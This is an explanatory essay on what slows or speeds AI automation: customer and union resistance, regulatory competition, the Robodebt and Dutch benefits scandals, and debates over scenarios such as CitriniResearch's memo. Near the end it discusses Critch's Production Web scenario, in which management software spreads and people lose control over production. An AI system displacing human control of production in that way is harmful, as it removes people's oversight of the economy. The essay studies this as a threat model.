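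Some firms automate without creating a conflict they later have to settle. Ingka Group, which runs most IKEA stores, introduced a chatbot that can handle about 47 per cent of customer enquiries. It retrained many of the staff as interior design advisers instead of cutting around 8,500 jobs. Its design business had revenue of €1.3 billion in 2024, though it may have earned some of that without the retraining. IKEA had a service to sell that needed more people, and a company without one would have found retraining harder to justify.

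### Why unpopular systems survive

Self-checkout tills and automated telephone menus have annoyed people for years, but too few customers have left to stop either from spreading. Both are "so-so technologies", which displace workers for little gain. In Brown's article, Daron Acemoglu describes tills that are slow, scan badly and often get stuck. He also says that no customer uses a company more because it has automated its phone line. But self-checkout saves the shop a cashier's wages, and few shoppers will drive to another supermarket to avoid losing a few minutes.

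Customers can stop a change like this if the firm would lose more profit from their leaving than it would save. Suppose, using invented figures, that a firm pays 5 for a person to answer an enquiry and 1 for software to do it, and loses 200 in future profit whenever a customer leaves. If 3 per cent of the people who deal only with software leave, the firm loses 6 per enquiry to save 4. If the software instead passes the hardest fifth of enquiries to a person, each enquiry costs 2 on average, a saving of 3. If only 0.5 per cent of customers then leave, the firm loses 1 per enquiry and is better off by 2.

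The calculation changes when all of the firm's rivals have dropped their staff, because unhappy customers then have less reason to switch. Suppose only 0.5 per cent leave if the firm uses software alone, and 0.1 per cent if it keeps people for the hard cases.

| Per enquiry | Saving | Net gain if rivals keep staff | Net gain if rivals use software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 4 | −2 | 3 |
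| Software, with people for the hardest fifth | 3 | 2 | 2.8 |

While its rivals keep their staff, a firm does best with a mix of staff and software, which resembles what Klarna chose. Once all its rivals have switched to software alone, the firm does slightly better by switching too. A firm that switches first loses, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma. Customers can therefore hold back a change for a long time, but they can lose that power quickly if several large firms switch together, for instance because the firms buy the same product or face the same recession.

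The table leaves out the customers a firm could gain by keeping people. When rivals use only software, the mixed service earns 0.2 less per enquiry, so it would need to attract one extra customer per 1,000 enquiries to make up the difference. But shoppers would have to know before buying which company had people to help them, and most find out only when something goes wrong. Siemiatkowski's public promise that customers can always reach a human makes sense as an attempt to solve this problem. Volvo had trouble selling safety that buyers couldn't see. Good service is easier to notice, but only after a customer has needed it.

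For customers to make a firm reverse course, they also need to be the people harmed. At New York's test stations they weren't, so competition for customers encouraged stations to cheat. Duolingo's users weren't harmed much either. They could sympathise with the contractors, but the lessons still worked and were often free, so a boycott mainly meant giving up something the users enjoyed to help someone else.

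When the customer is another company, whether it objects depends on who bears the harm. Siemiatkowski expects Klarna to keep the employees who deal with large retailers such as Nike and Shein, because those relationships need "human connection". Large business customers can evidently insist on talking to a person, but they have much less reason to object when a supplier treats other people worse. A retailer that hires an outside call centre sees the lower bill every month, while its shoppers wait on the line. The retailer will notice the harm only if shoppers complain or leave, and it may blame something else.

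### Contracts that limit automation

Workers can avoid some of these problems by negotiating limits before firms automate. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months in 2023. The contract that ended the strike barred studios from requiring writers to use AI and from treating AI-generated text as source material, which would have reduced writers' credit and pay. Studios also had to tell writers when they gave them AI-generated material. The contract still let writers use AI if the studio agreed, and it left open whether studios could train AI on existing scripts, so it controlled who benefited from the technology more than whether anyone used it.

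Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts won a stricter limit after striking for three days in October 2024. The six-year contract they approved the following February bans port equipment that works without any people, but lets employers introduce other new machinery if they meet conditions on staffing.

Both contracts cover most of the large employers in their industry or region, so a studio or port that keeps its workers need not fear being undercut by a competitor under the same contract. New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol protected filling stations from each other in the same way. Here too, the protection doesn't extend to competition from outside. Shipping companies can send some cargo through the West Coast, where a different union represents the dockworkers and some terminals are already automated, and viewers can watch films and videos by people who never signed the writers'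 contract.

Contracts also expire, and the dockworkers will have to renegotiate theirs in 2030. What they can win then will depend on how much damage a strike would still do. The ban on fully automated equipment helps them because a port that needs people to run its cranes can't easily operate during a strike. Call-centre workers have less bargaining power once software answers most calls, since a strike would leave only the hardest enquiries unanswered.

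## Do governments loosen rules and automate their own work under the same pressure?

A law can bind every firm in a country, not only the employers who sign a union contract. But governments that compete for business may drop laws that slow harmful changes, as some do in version 1c of Critch's Production Web. Governments may also adopt harmful methods themselves when they replace officials with software. These claims are separate, because a government can loosen its rules without automating anything and can automate a welfare office even if it fears no competitor.

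### When strict rules drive business away, and when they spread

Regulatory competition is when governments change their rules to attract or keep business. A race to the bottom is a prisoner's dilemma between governments, in which each can win jobs from the others by loosening a rule that protects its residents. This happens only if firms can move, the rule costs them enough to make moving worthwhile, and governments value the jobs more than the protection.

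Strict rules can also spread. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect", after the state's standards for car exhaust. A firm that wants to sell in a large market with strict rules may find it cheapest to follow those rules everywhere. Suppose a firm sells 1,000 units and earns 20 on each before compliance costs, and a strict state's rule adds 2 to the cost of each unit that complies. The firm can comply everywhere, pay a fixed sum to maintain a second version for other states, or leave the strict state. The table uses invented figures to show its profit under each option.

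| Sales in the strict state | Cost of a second version | Comply everywhere | Two versions | Leave the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2,500 | 18,000 | 17,200 | 17,000 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 18,000 | 17,400 | 19,000 |
| 150 | 500 | 18,000 | 19,200 | 17,000 |

The rule spreads only in the first row, where the state is large and a second version is expensive. If the state is small, the firm leaves. If a second version is cheap, the firm follows the rule only in the strict state.

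### How often do governments race to the bottom?

If competition makes governments loosen rules, it should do so fastest in company law, because an American company can register in any state without moving its offices or staff. About two thirds of the 500 largest American companies have registered in Delaware, which has about 0.3 per cent of the country's population. In 1974 the lawyer William Cary argued that Delaware attracted companies by favouring managers over shareholders. If so, investors should pay less for Delaware companies. Robert Daines (2001) found that they paid more in 12 of the 16 years he studied, and Guhan Subramanian (2004) found that they paid more only for small companies and that this difference disappeared after 1996. Neither result suggests that Delaware's law harmed shareholders. But Delaware does respond to the threat of losing companies. In March 2025, after Tesla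 and several others had registered elsewhere, the state made it harder for shareholders to sue over deals with controlling owners.

Factories are harder to move, but a place can still lose jobs when its pollution rules are strict. Michael Greenstone (2002) compared US counties that met federal air-quality standards with counties that didn't and therefore faced stricter rules. Between 1972 and 1987, the counties under stricter rules lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the others. Some of those jobs probably moved to other counties, so the national loss was smaller. David Konisky (2007) examined whether states compete by enforcing pollution law less. From 1985 to 2000, states adjusted their enforcement to that of rival states, but he did not find that they responded mainly to rivals with weaker enforcement, as a race to the bottom would require.

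There is clearer evidence of a race to the bottom in labour standards. Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati (2013) found that between 1985 and 2002, countries tended to weaken their protection of workers when others did. The effect was stronger for enforcement than for written law, so governments may respond to competition by enforcing laws less, without changing them. Layna Mosley and Saika Uno (2007) studied 90 developing countries over a similar period. They found that labour rights were weaker where countries traded more but stronger where they received more foreign investment, so competition does not always weaken the rules.

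### Why did the EU postpone its AI rules?

The EU's AI Act applies to AI systems sold or used in the EU wherever their makers are based, so a firm can't avoid it by moving abroad. Its duties for high-risk systems cover uses such as hiring, education and access to essential public services, and were due to start on 2 August 2026. Amendments described in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) postponed most of these duties to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

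Competition was one of the stated reasons for the proposal. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, links it to the Commission's aim of making the EU more competitive. She quotes a report in which Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned that excessive regulation could put European companies at a disadvantage. China Daily (2025) reported that the Commission also wanted to head off criticism from large technology companies.

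Another reason for the delay was that the technical standards firms were supposed to follow to prove compliance were unfinished, and several member states had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the law. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) therefore calls the reason operational rather than political. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the vote of 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions, says the delay was meant to prevent legal uncertainty.

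If lawmakers had mainly wanted to attract business, they would probably have removed duties instead of postponing them. They kept most duties, banned AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent, and gave the EU's AI Office more power. White & Case advises businesses that the extra time doesn't materially reduce the work they must do. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act regulates too much, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real.

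The savings were also small. The Commission estimated that its proposal would save at most €429.5 million a year, or less than €1 per EU resident. Over half of that came from dropping a duty to train staff in using AI, which lawmakers softened but didn't abolish. The delay accounted for €68 million to €204 million. The unfinished standards better explain the delay, while worry about competitiveness explains why the Commission was looking for rules to ease. If the EU postponed the duties again once the standards were ready, that would be much stronger evidence of regulatory competition.

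### American states copy one another

In September 2025 California passed SB 53, which makes developers of the most advanced AI models publish their safety frameworks and protects employees who report dangers. It did so despite having more AI business to lose than any other state. Of the world's 50 top AI companies, 32 are based there, according to the California Governor's Office (*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom presented the law as good for both safety and growth, and as a response to inaction in Congress. He had little reason to fear that companies would leave, since more than half of the world's venture capital for AI start-ups went to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2024.

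New York's RAISE Act started out stricter than California's law and moved towards it. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the text with California's, almost word for word, and that legislators then negotiated some stronger measures back in. She signed the final version in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) recounts that the bill lost its requirement for outside audits during negotiations heavily influenced by the industry. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the closer match with California because it made expectations clearer for companies that work in more than one state. Lobbying and a wish for uniform rules explain the change at least as well as a fear of losing business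 would.

Illinois then restored the audit requirement that New York had dropped. A law signed in July 2026 requires the leading developers to have their safety frameworks audited every year. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the law as building on the other two to create a national standard led by the states. The audits begin in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm also expects the three laws to work as a national standard, because developers will offer the same models in those states as in the rest of the country.

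This is the California effect, and the first row of the table explains it. A safety framework describes how a company builds and manages a model, so it would make little sense to have one for Illinois but not for Texas. But the three laws mostly require companies to disclose and check what they already do. A rule that forced a developer to give up a profitable product might not spread as easily.

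In May 2026, Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a weaker one based on notices to the public. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI and the federal Justice Department were suing over the original law at the time. Federal pressure therefore seems at least as likely a reason for the change as competition from other states.

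### Washington cites the race with other countries

The federal government has most openly cited competition as a reason to weaken rules. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funding. The White House adviser David Sacks said that 50 different sets of state rules could "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws it considered too burdensome.

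AI companies would save money under a single light rule whether or not the United States had a foreign rival, so lower costs are probably a second reason. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that such a rule would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that the group's economist assumed. More than nine tenths of the estimate therefore depends on the assumption that state laws are slowing adoption.

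The argument has not persuaded most legislators. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that after Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, one of the two sponsors of the main House bill was rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. At a panel the following month, CCIA's chief executive warned that some services might leave states where compliance became too difficult (Keith, 2026, in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*), which is a more credible threat to a small state than to California.

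### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that a government can automate its work in harmful ways without any competitor. The scheme was meant to recover welfare overpayments going back to 2010, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). The system compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their yearly income from tax records. If the two seemed to conflict, it issued a debt notice that no official had checked, according to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*.

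The error was to spread a year's income evenly across all 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims A$500 a fortnight for the other half. Averaging makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If people who earn that much can't claim the benefit, the system bills her for all 13 payments, or A$6,500, although she was entitled to every one.

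Mortgage Business reports that the Robodebt scheme claimed A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. The government took more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. The official inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

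Critics had publicly attacked the Robodebt scheme by the end of 2016, but it continued for three more years, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's report. People could appeal, and tribunals repeatedly rejected the use of averaged income (Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*). But each decision settled only one person's case, and the system kept running. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, and the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful at about the same time. A settlement worth A$1.2 billion followed in 2020. JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) reports that the inquiry found Robodebt "neither fair nor legal".

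Human checks would have cost far less than the settlement. If officials had spent one working day on each of 400,000 people, the checks would have taken about 1,800 years of work and cost about A$180 million, assuming A$100,000 a year per official.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wanted to catch fraud in childcare benefits without examining every application. From 2013 it used a model that gave applications a risk score, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but Amnesty International (2021) found that officials received no explanation for the scores. If a parent had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a signature, the authority often demanded a whole year's benefits back. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. An early official estimate was that about 26,000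 parents were affected, and later counts are higher.

Software caused only part of this harm. Officials chose to read the law as requiring full repayment. They had treated some families this way before 2013, and the highest administrative court supported them until October 2019. Journalists and a few members of parliament exposed the practice, a parliamentary inquiry condemned it in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later.

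Neither agency had a rival that could replace it, so the pressure came from budgets and from politicians who wanted to look tough on fraud. The lack of competition probably made the harm last longer, because welfare claimants can't switch governments the way customers can leave a bank that sends them false bills. Elections didn't help much either. Australia's government won re-election in May 2019 while Robodebt was still running, and the Dutch prime minister's party won again two months after his government resigned. In both countries, it took years for the government to face consequences for the harm it caused.

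A newer example is the US Department of Transportation, which regulates the safety of aircraft, cars and pipelines. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Its top lawyer told staff that rules didn't have to be perfect, only good enough, and the aim was to have a draft ready for review within 30 days. Here too the motive was speed, and no other agency was competing to write the same rules. American law still requires the department to publish most proposed rules, consider the public's comments and explain its decisions. If the staff who do this can't keep up, they will face the same choice as the software company whose reviewers fell behind.

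### Laws that keep people in the decision

Some laws require a person to take part in a decision even when software could make it more cheaply. On 30 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act (PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*). From July 2027, employers may not discipline or fire someone based solely on an automated system. If they rely mainly on such a system, a person has to confirm the decision using other evidence, such as personnel records, and the employer has to tell the worker how the decision was made (National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026)). National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that flags an employee as often absent. If the reviewer finds that she was on protected leave, the employer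 can't use the software's result against her.

California's new law protects workers from mistaken dismissal, but the new rules mostly don't address using AI to do people's jobs, according to Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*. An employer may still automate a whole department. If that leads to a mass layoff, a companion law, SB 951, requires the employer to state in its layoff notice which jobs the technology is replacing.

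In 2025, Newsom had vetoed a broader version that also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors. The California Chamber of Commerce had campaigned against AI rules that it said could hurt the state's competitiveness, according to Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*. Newsom gave other reasons for his veto, saying that the bill was too broad and that forthcoming privacy regulations already covered part of it (Elletson (2025), *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). Competition may have influenced him, but it didn't stop him from signing the narrower bill a year later.

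Professional licensing does more to preserve jobs, because it reserves some work for qualified people. Another new California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement. Liability works indirectly, as with the hospitals that use software to predict sepsis. Governments can remove or weaken each of these frictions, and organisations can sometimes get around them without a legal change.

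| Friction | Why people stay | How it can be removed or weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Only a qualified person may do the work | Legislators redefine the work, or one licence holder signs for the output of many machines |
| Liability | Whoever uses the software pays for its mistakes | Legislators grant immunity, or contracts shift the cost to someone else |
| Appeal rights | The organisation has to defend its decisions to an outsider | Legislators narrow the right, or the organisation gives way in single cases and keeps the system |
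| Ban on fully automated decisions | A person has to confirm the result | Legislators add exceptions, or reviewers approve results without checking them |

Governments are already moving to loosen some rules. The White House proposal of March 2026 would remove one form of liability by stopping states from penalising AI developers when someone else uses their product unlawfully. The UK relaxed its restrictions on fully automated decisions in 2025 and now allows many more of them if people can contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

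The requirement for human review is the easiest to keep in name only. A manager who has to confirm 200 automated decisions in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. She may approve nearly all of them, especially if, like the Dutch officials, she can't see the reasons behind them.

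## How can a scenario account for slow adoption and resistance?

Scenario writers have to judge how much each friction will slow a change and how long that friction will last, because effective human review leads to a different future from review in name only. In February 2026, two financial firms made opposite judgements. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, by the investment research publisher CitriniResearch (2026), is an imaginary memo from June 2028, when AI has pushed American unemployment to 10.2 per cent and share prices have fallen by 38 per cent. Two days after its release, the trading firm Citadel Securities replied with *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Flight, 2026).

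### A spiral with "no natural brake"

The imaginary memo begins with software companies. AI coding tools let a competent programmer copy the main functions of a business product within weeks, so customers demand discounts and threaten to build their own versions. ServiceNow, a real company, charges for each employee who uses its software. In the story, its customers cut 15 per cent of their staff and cancel the same share of their licences. ServiceNow then dismisses 15 per cent of its own staff and spends the savings on AI. CitriniResearch expects the most threatened companies to adopt AI fastest, because the alternative is to "sit still and die slower".

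In the scenario, AI shopping assistants compare every price and cancel forgotten subscriptions. Insurers lose the 15 to 20 per cent of premiums that they had earned from customers who renewed without looking elsewhere. If customers no longer stay with a firm out of habit, it is more plausible that firms must follow their rivals or fail.

In the scenario, laid-off office workers spend less, and the companies that sell to them protect their profits by buying more AI. They pay for it with the wages they save by replacing staff. A company that used to spend $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI, so its AI spending quadruples while its total spending falls. Later, software companies default on their loans and unemployed professionals struggle to pay their mortgages, while politicians argue about what to do.

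In this story, the harm reaches the adopters as lost sales, but they respond by automating more. As in the over-automation model, no firm can stop this alone. But a spiral can end by itself. If every 100 layoffs reduce spending enough to cause 50 more, those 50 cause another 25, and so on, so the total approaches 200. The spiral has no natural brake only if every 100 layoffs cause at least 100 more.

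The memo's figures put it close to that point. White-collar workers hold half of all jobs and account for about 75 per cent of discretionary spending (spending on things people could do without). When white-collar employment falls by 2 per cent, or 1 per cent of all jobs, discretionary spending falls by 3 to 4 per cent. If a third of all jobs depend on this spending and shrink in proportion to it, the loss of the first 1 per cent of jobs leads to the loss of another 1 to 1.3 per cent, and the spiral continues.

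But if 2 per cent of white-collar workers lost their jobs and stopped all discretionary spending, that spending would fall by only 1.5 per cent. This would eliminate another 0.5 per cent of jobs, so the spiral would double the first losses and then stop. For spending to fall by 3 or 4 per cent, the layoffs would have to hit mainly the highest earners or frighten people who still have jobs into saving more. CitriniResearch expects both, but the claim that nothing would stop the spiral depends on how large these effects are. Later rounds of layoffs would also hit waiters and shop assistants, who have less to spend.

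### What Citadel Securities replied

Citadel Securities (2026) pointed to a survey in which the share of people using AI at work every day was stable. It mainly argued that new technologies spread along an S-curve. Adoption starts slowly, speeds up as costs fall and levels off when the remaining potential users have less to gain. AI may help improve itself, but firms still have to reorganise, win regulators' approval and find enough electricity.

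Computing costs also limit adoption. Replacing office workers would take far more computing power than firms use now, and the extra demand would raise its price. Firms would stop replacing people in any task where the machine cost more than the person.

Neither point rules out a fast change. An S-curve can take three years or thirty, and in both cases adoption looks slow at first. How much computing costs limit adoption depends on how much cheaper AI is to begin with. In the memo, an AI agent costs $200 a month and does the work of a product manager paid $180,000 a year, so its price would have to rise 75-fold to match the manager's salary. The gap is probably smaller at real prices. The software company that doubled its pull requests was spending $856 a month per developer on a single coding tool, and it still employed the developers.

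Citadel Securities also objected to the idea of "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. If firms produce more at lower cost, either prices fall or profits rise, and someone can spend or invest the difference. Measured output can't keep rising unless consumption, investment, government spending or net exports rise too. This is a good objection to the early part of the story, but it doesn't rule out a recession, in which output falls, as it does in the memo by mid-2027.

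The reply lists five conditions for a lasting slump: much faster adoption, near-total replacement of labour, no government response, little new investment and unlimited growth in computing power. A shorter recession requires much less. The United States lost about 6 per cent of its jobs in roughly two years around the 2008 financial crisis, without any technology replacing most workers.

Workers could also lose without a slump. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports that the analyst Paul Kedrosky raised the possibility of an "Engels' pause", named for a period in early industrial Britain when output per person grew but wages stagnated. A scenario with only two endings, collapse or shared prosperity, would leave out this possibility.

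### Who had an interest, and what has happened since?

Both firms had commercial reasons to publish. CitriniResearch makes its name with striking investment ideas. According to Lichtenberg, it became the top finance publication on the newsletter site Substack after identifying early opportunities in AI and weight-loss drugs. Citadel Securities is a market maker, which earns money by standing ready to buy and sell shares and other assets. Its reply carries a notice that it is for professional clients and isn't investment research. Cingari (2026), in *Yardeni Pushes Back On Citrini's AI Apocalypse*, describes a market panic after the memo appeared, so a firm with the right holdings could have profited from either view. Neither firm states its holdings in its text.

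So far, events have matched the reply better than the memo. Unemployment was 4.28 per cent when Citadel Securities wrote the reply, and 4.3 per cent in the spring, as Fortune (2026) reported. By November it had fallen to 4.0 per cent. In the memo, layoffs caused by AI begin in early 2026 and job openings have fallen by 15 per cent by October. According to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026), 2026 actually brought more hiring than 2025 and few layoffs. Factories and construction firms added jobs, partly because of the data-centre boom. Infokava's *US jobs market unexpectedly stalls* (2026) reports that job postings on the website Indeed were 7.9 per cent higher than a year earlier.

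In the memo, interest rates on government bonds also fall because investors expect weak spending. In reality, inflation was 3.8 per cent in October, and markets expected the central bank to raise its rate. Wages had grown by only 3 per cent, so pay adjusted for inflation fell, as it does in the memo, but rising prices alone could explain that.

The labour market then weakened. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and officials revised earlier estimates down by another 78,000 (PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026)). The low unemployment rate also leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November* (2026) reports that the labour force was about 1.04 million smaller than a year earlier. Even if all of those people were counted as unemployed,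 the rate would be only about 4.6 per cent. Economists think many of them retired or were immigrants who left or never came.

The largest job losses in November were in leisure, hospitality and transport, which are not the jobs AI takes first in the memo. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak hiring to interest rates and inflation. Long-term unemployment fits the memo better. People who had been out of work for at least 27 weeks made up 28 per cent of the unemployed, which Infokava reports is the highest share outside a recession since 1950. But the memo's recession doesn't begin until 2027, so these data test only the memo's opening.

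### How much difference does speed make?

Suppose AI can eventually do 20 per cent of today's jobs, and firms adopt it along a logistic curve, a common formula for an S-curve. If t is the number of years since half of those jobs disappeared, the share already gone is

1 / (1 + e^(−kt)),

where k sets how steep the curve is. Going from 10 to 90 per cent takes T = 4.39/k years. The curve is steepest in the middle, where it rises by k/4, or 1.10/T, a year. At the peak, firms therefore eliminate 20 per cent × 1.10/T of all jobs a year.

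The table shows this peak for three speeds. The third column assumes an economy with 150 million jobs. The last column shows how long displaced workers would have to stay unemployed, on average, for unemployment to rise from 4.3 per cent to the memo's 10.2 per cent.

| Years from 10% to 90% | Jobs eliminated a year at the peak | Jobs eliminated a month | Time out of work needed for 10.2% unemployment |
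|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.3% | 915,000 | 10 months |
| 10 | 2.2% | 275,000 | 2 years 9 months |
| 30 | 0.7% | 92,000 | Over 8 years |

American employers dismiss about 1 per cent of their workers in an ordinary month, or about 12 per cent a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If firms made all the cuts through layoffs, dismissals would rise by about 60 per cent at the peak of the three-year curve, 18 per cent at the peak of the ten-year curve and 6 per cent at the peak of the thirty-year curve. But most ordinary turnover moves people between jobs that continue to exist, whereas in this example the jobs disappear and displaced workers need new ones elsewhere.

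A slower change also requires fewer layoffs. At the peak, half of the exposed jobs remain, which is 10 per cent of all jobs. If a fifth of the people in them leave each year, as at Klarna, firms can eliminate 2 per cent of all jobs a year by not replacing them. That is nearly enough for the ten-year curve and more than enough for the thirty-year one. On the three-year curve, firms would have to dismiss most of the people affected. On the slower curves, beginners would instead find it harder to get their first jobs.

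All three curves end with 20 per cent of jobs gone, so a writer interested only in the distant future could use any of them. But the choice of curve may determine what happens in a story about a financial crisis, an election or a wave of strikes.

### Where do other analyses put friction?

*AI 2027* (April 2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, is a scenario about an American company whose AI speeds up the company's own research. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, models wages as machines take over increasingly complex tasks. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic model whose assumptions users can change online. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked economists, AI experts and experienced forecasters what would happen to the American economy at three levels of AI ability in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026).

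| Analysis | Friction it includes | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Limited computing power for research; a decision to slow down | The decision separates the two endings |
| Korinek and Suh | Time until machines can do every task (5 or 20 years in their main cases); time needed to build up capital | Changes when wages collapse, but not whether they do |
| *GATE* | Extra cost of expanding quickly; displaced workers who can't move to other tasks; investors' uncertainty | Greater uncertainty should slow investment and automation; users can test the other settings |
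| Karger and colleagues | Whatever each forecaster expects | At the highest level of AI ability, the middle half of economists expect growth of 2.9% to 4.5% a year by 2030 |

In *AI 2027*, slow adoption by ordinary firms would change little, because the company that matters most uses its own AI and so has no customers to persuade and few old systems to connect. This reasoning doesn't apply to scenarios about the whole economy, such as the Production Web. In Korinek and Suh's scenario, wages collapse only if machines eventually do every task. If some work always remained for people, wages could keep rising, so a friction that permanently protected enough jobs could prevent the collapse rather than just delay it.

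*GATE* includes the cost of building data centres and other equipment quickly. It models two extremes for displaced workers, in which either all move smoothly to other tasks or none ever works again. A single imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximise people's consumption over time. The model therefore has no rivals forcing one another to automate, and no customers or voters resisting. It can show how investment costs delay automation, but not whether competition overcomes other frictions.

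Karger and colleagues separated ability from adoption most clearly, telling participants that their scenarios described what AI could do and that regulation, social norms or integration problems might delay its use. They counted AI as able to do something only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as people. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Even in that scenario, the median economist expected AI to assist with only 24.2 per cent of working hours in 2030 and 62 per cent in 2050, compared with about 3 per cent in 2024.

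If AI's share of working hours followed a logistic curve ending at 100 per cent, it would rise from 10 to 90 per cent in about 12 years at the 2024 to 2030 pace, but in about 54 years at the pace after 2030. Economists either expect adoption to slow sharply just as AI becomes most capable, or think it will never reach many working hours.

The study also measured where forecasters disagree. In economists' forecasts of growth in 2030, disagreement about how fast AI will progress explains 0.3 per cent of the total variation, while disagreement about growth at a given level of AI ability explains 16.1 per cent. Most of the rest is each forecaster's own uncertainty. A writer who describes slow, medium and fast AI progress, with a single economic outcome for each, therefore leaves out most of what economists disagree about.

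Those disagreements concern new jobs and government policy as well as adoption. Different economists may also have imagined different AI systems under the same label, or given too much weight to the historical data the survey showed them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports in its summary that some economists based their expectations on how slowly electricity and computers raised productivity. Because their forecasts partly repeat the historical argument, they are not independent evidence that AI will spread slowly.

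### A procedure for scenario writers

The four premises and the adoption curve suggest the following steps.

1. Separate capability, adoption and harm, and give each its own date. The imaginary memo goes from what a coding tool can do, to what companies do with it, to mass unemployment, but each can happen without the next.
2. Give each of the four premises a range instead of treating it as true or false. Change one at a time to see which matters most.
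3. Add a branch in which people resist while they still have bargaining power, and one in which a crisis speeds up the adoption of technology that firms already have or can get cheaply.
4. Ask whether each friction prevents adoption or delays it. A delay stretches the curve, while prevention lowers the level at which it ends.
5. Name signs that would show which branch is happening, with dates.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong because delay and prevention can look alike for years. If a law permanently protects half of the exposed jobs and the rest disappear along the three-year curve, firms eliminate 3.7 per cent of all jobs a year at the peak. Without the law, the peak is also 3.7 per cent if adoption takes six years. The total loss is 10 per cent of all jobs in the first case and 20 per cent in the second.

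### Testing one step of the Production Web

In Critch's story, management software spreads quickly through companies in nearly every industry and replaces managers. Checking this claim requires a definition and a deadline. One possible test is to measure what share of companies let the software assign work to their staff without a manager's approval five years after it becomes as good as an average manager.

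This question is about adoption, assuming the capability exists. A later step covers the harm, which is people's loss of control over production. The ranges below are illustrative, but AT&T and the football makers of Sialkot changed slowly, which is a reason to make the ranges wide.

| Premise, as a question | Low | Middle | High | Final share if only this answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For what share of companies does the software lower the full cost? | 30% | 55% | 80% | 13–34% |
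| What share of those see this and act within five years without pressure from rivals? | 20% | 45% | 70% | 17–30% |
| What share of those that would otherwise wait do rivals push into adopting? | 10% | 30% | 50% | 19–28% |
| What share of adopters keep the software despite customers, workers and courts? | 50% | 70% | 90% | 17–30% |

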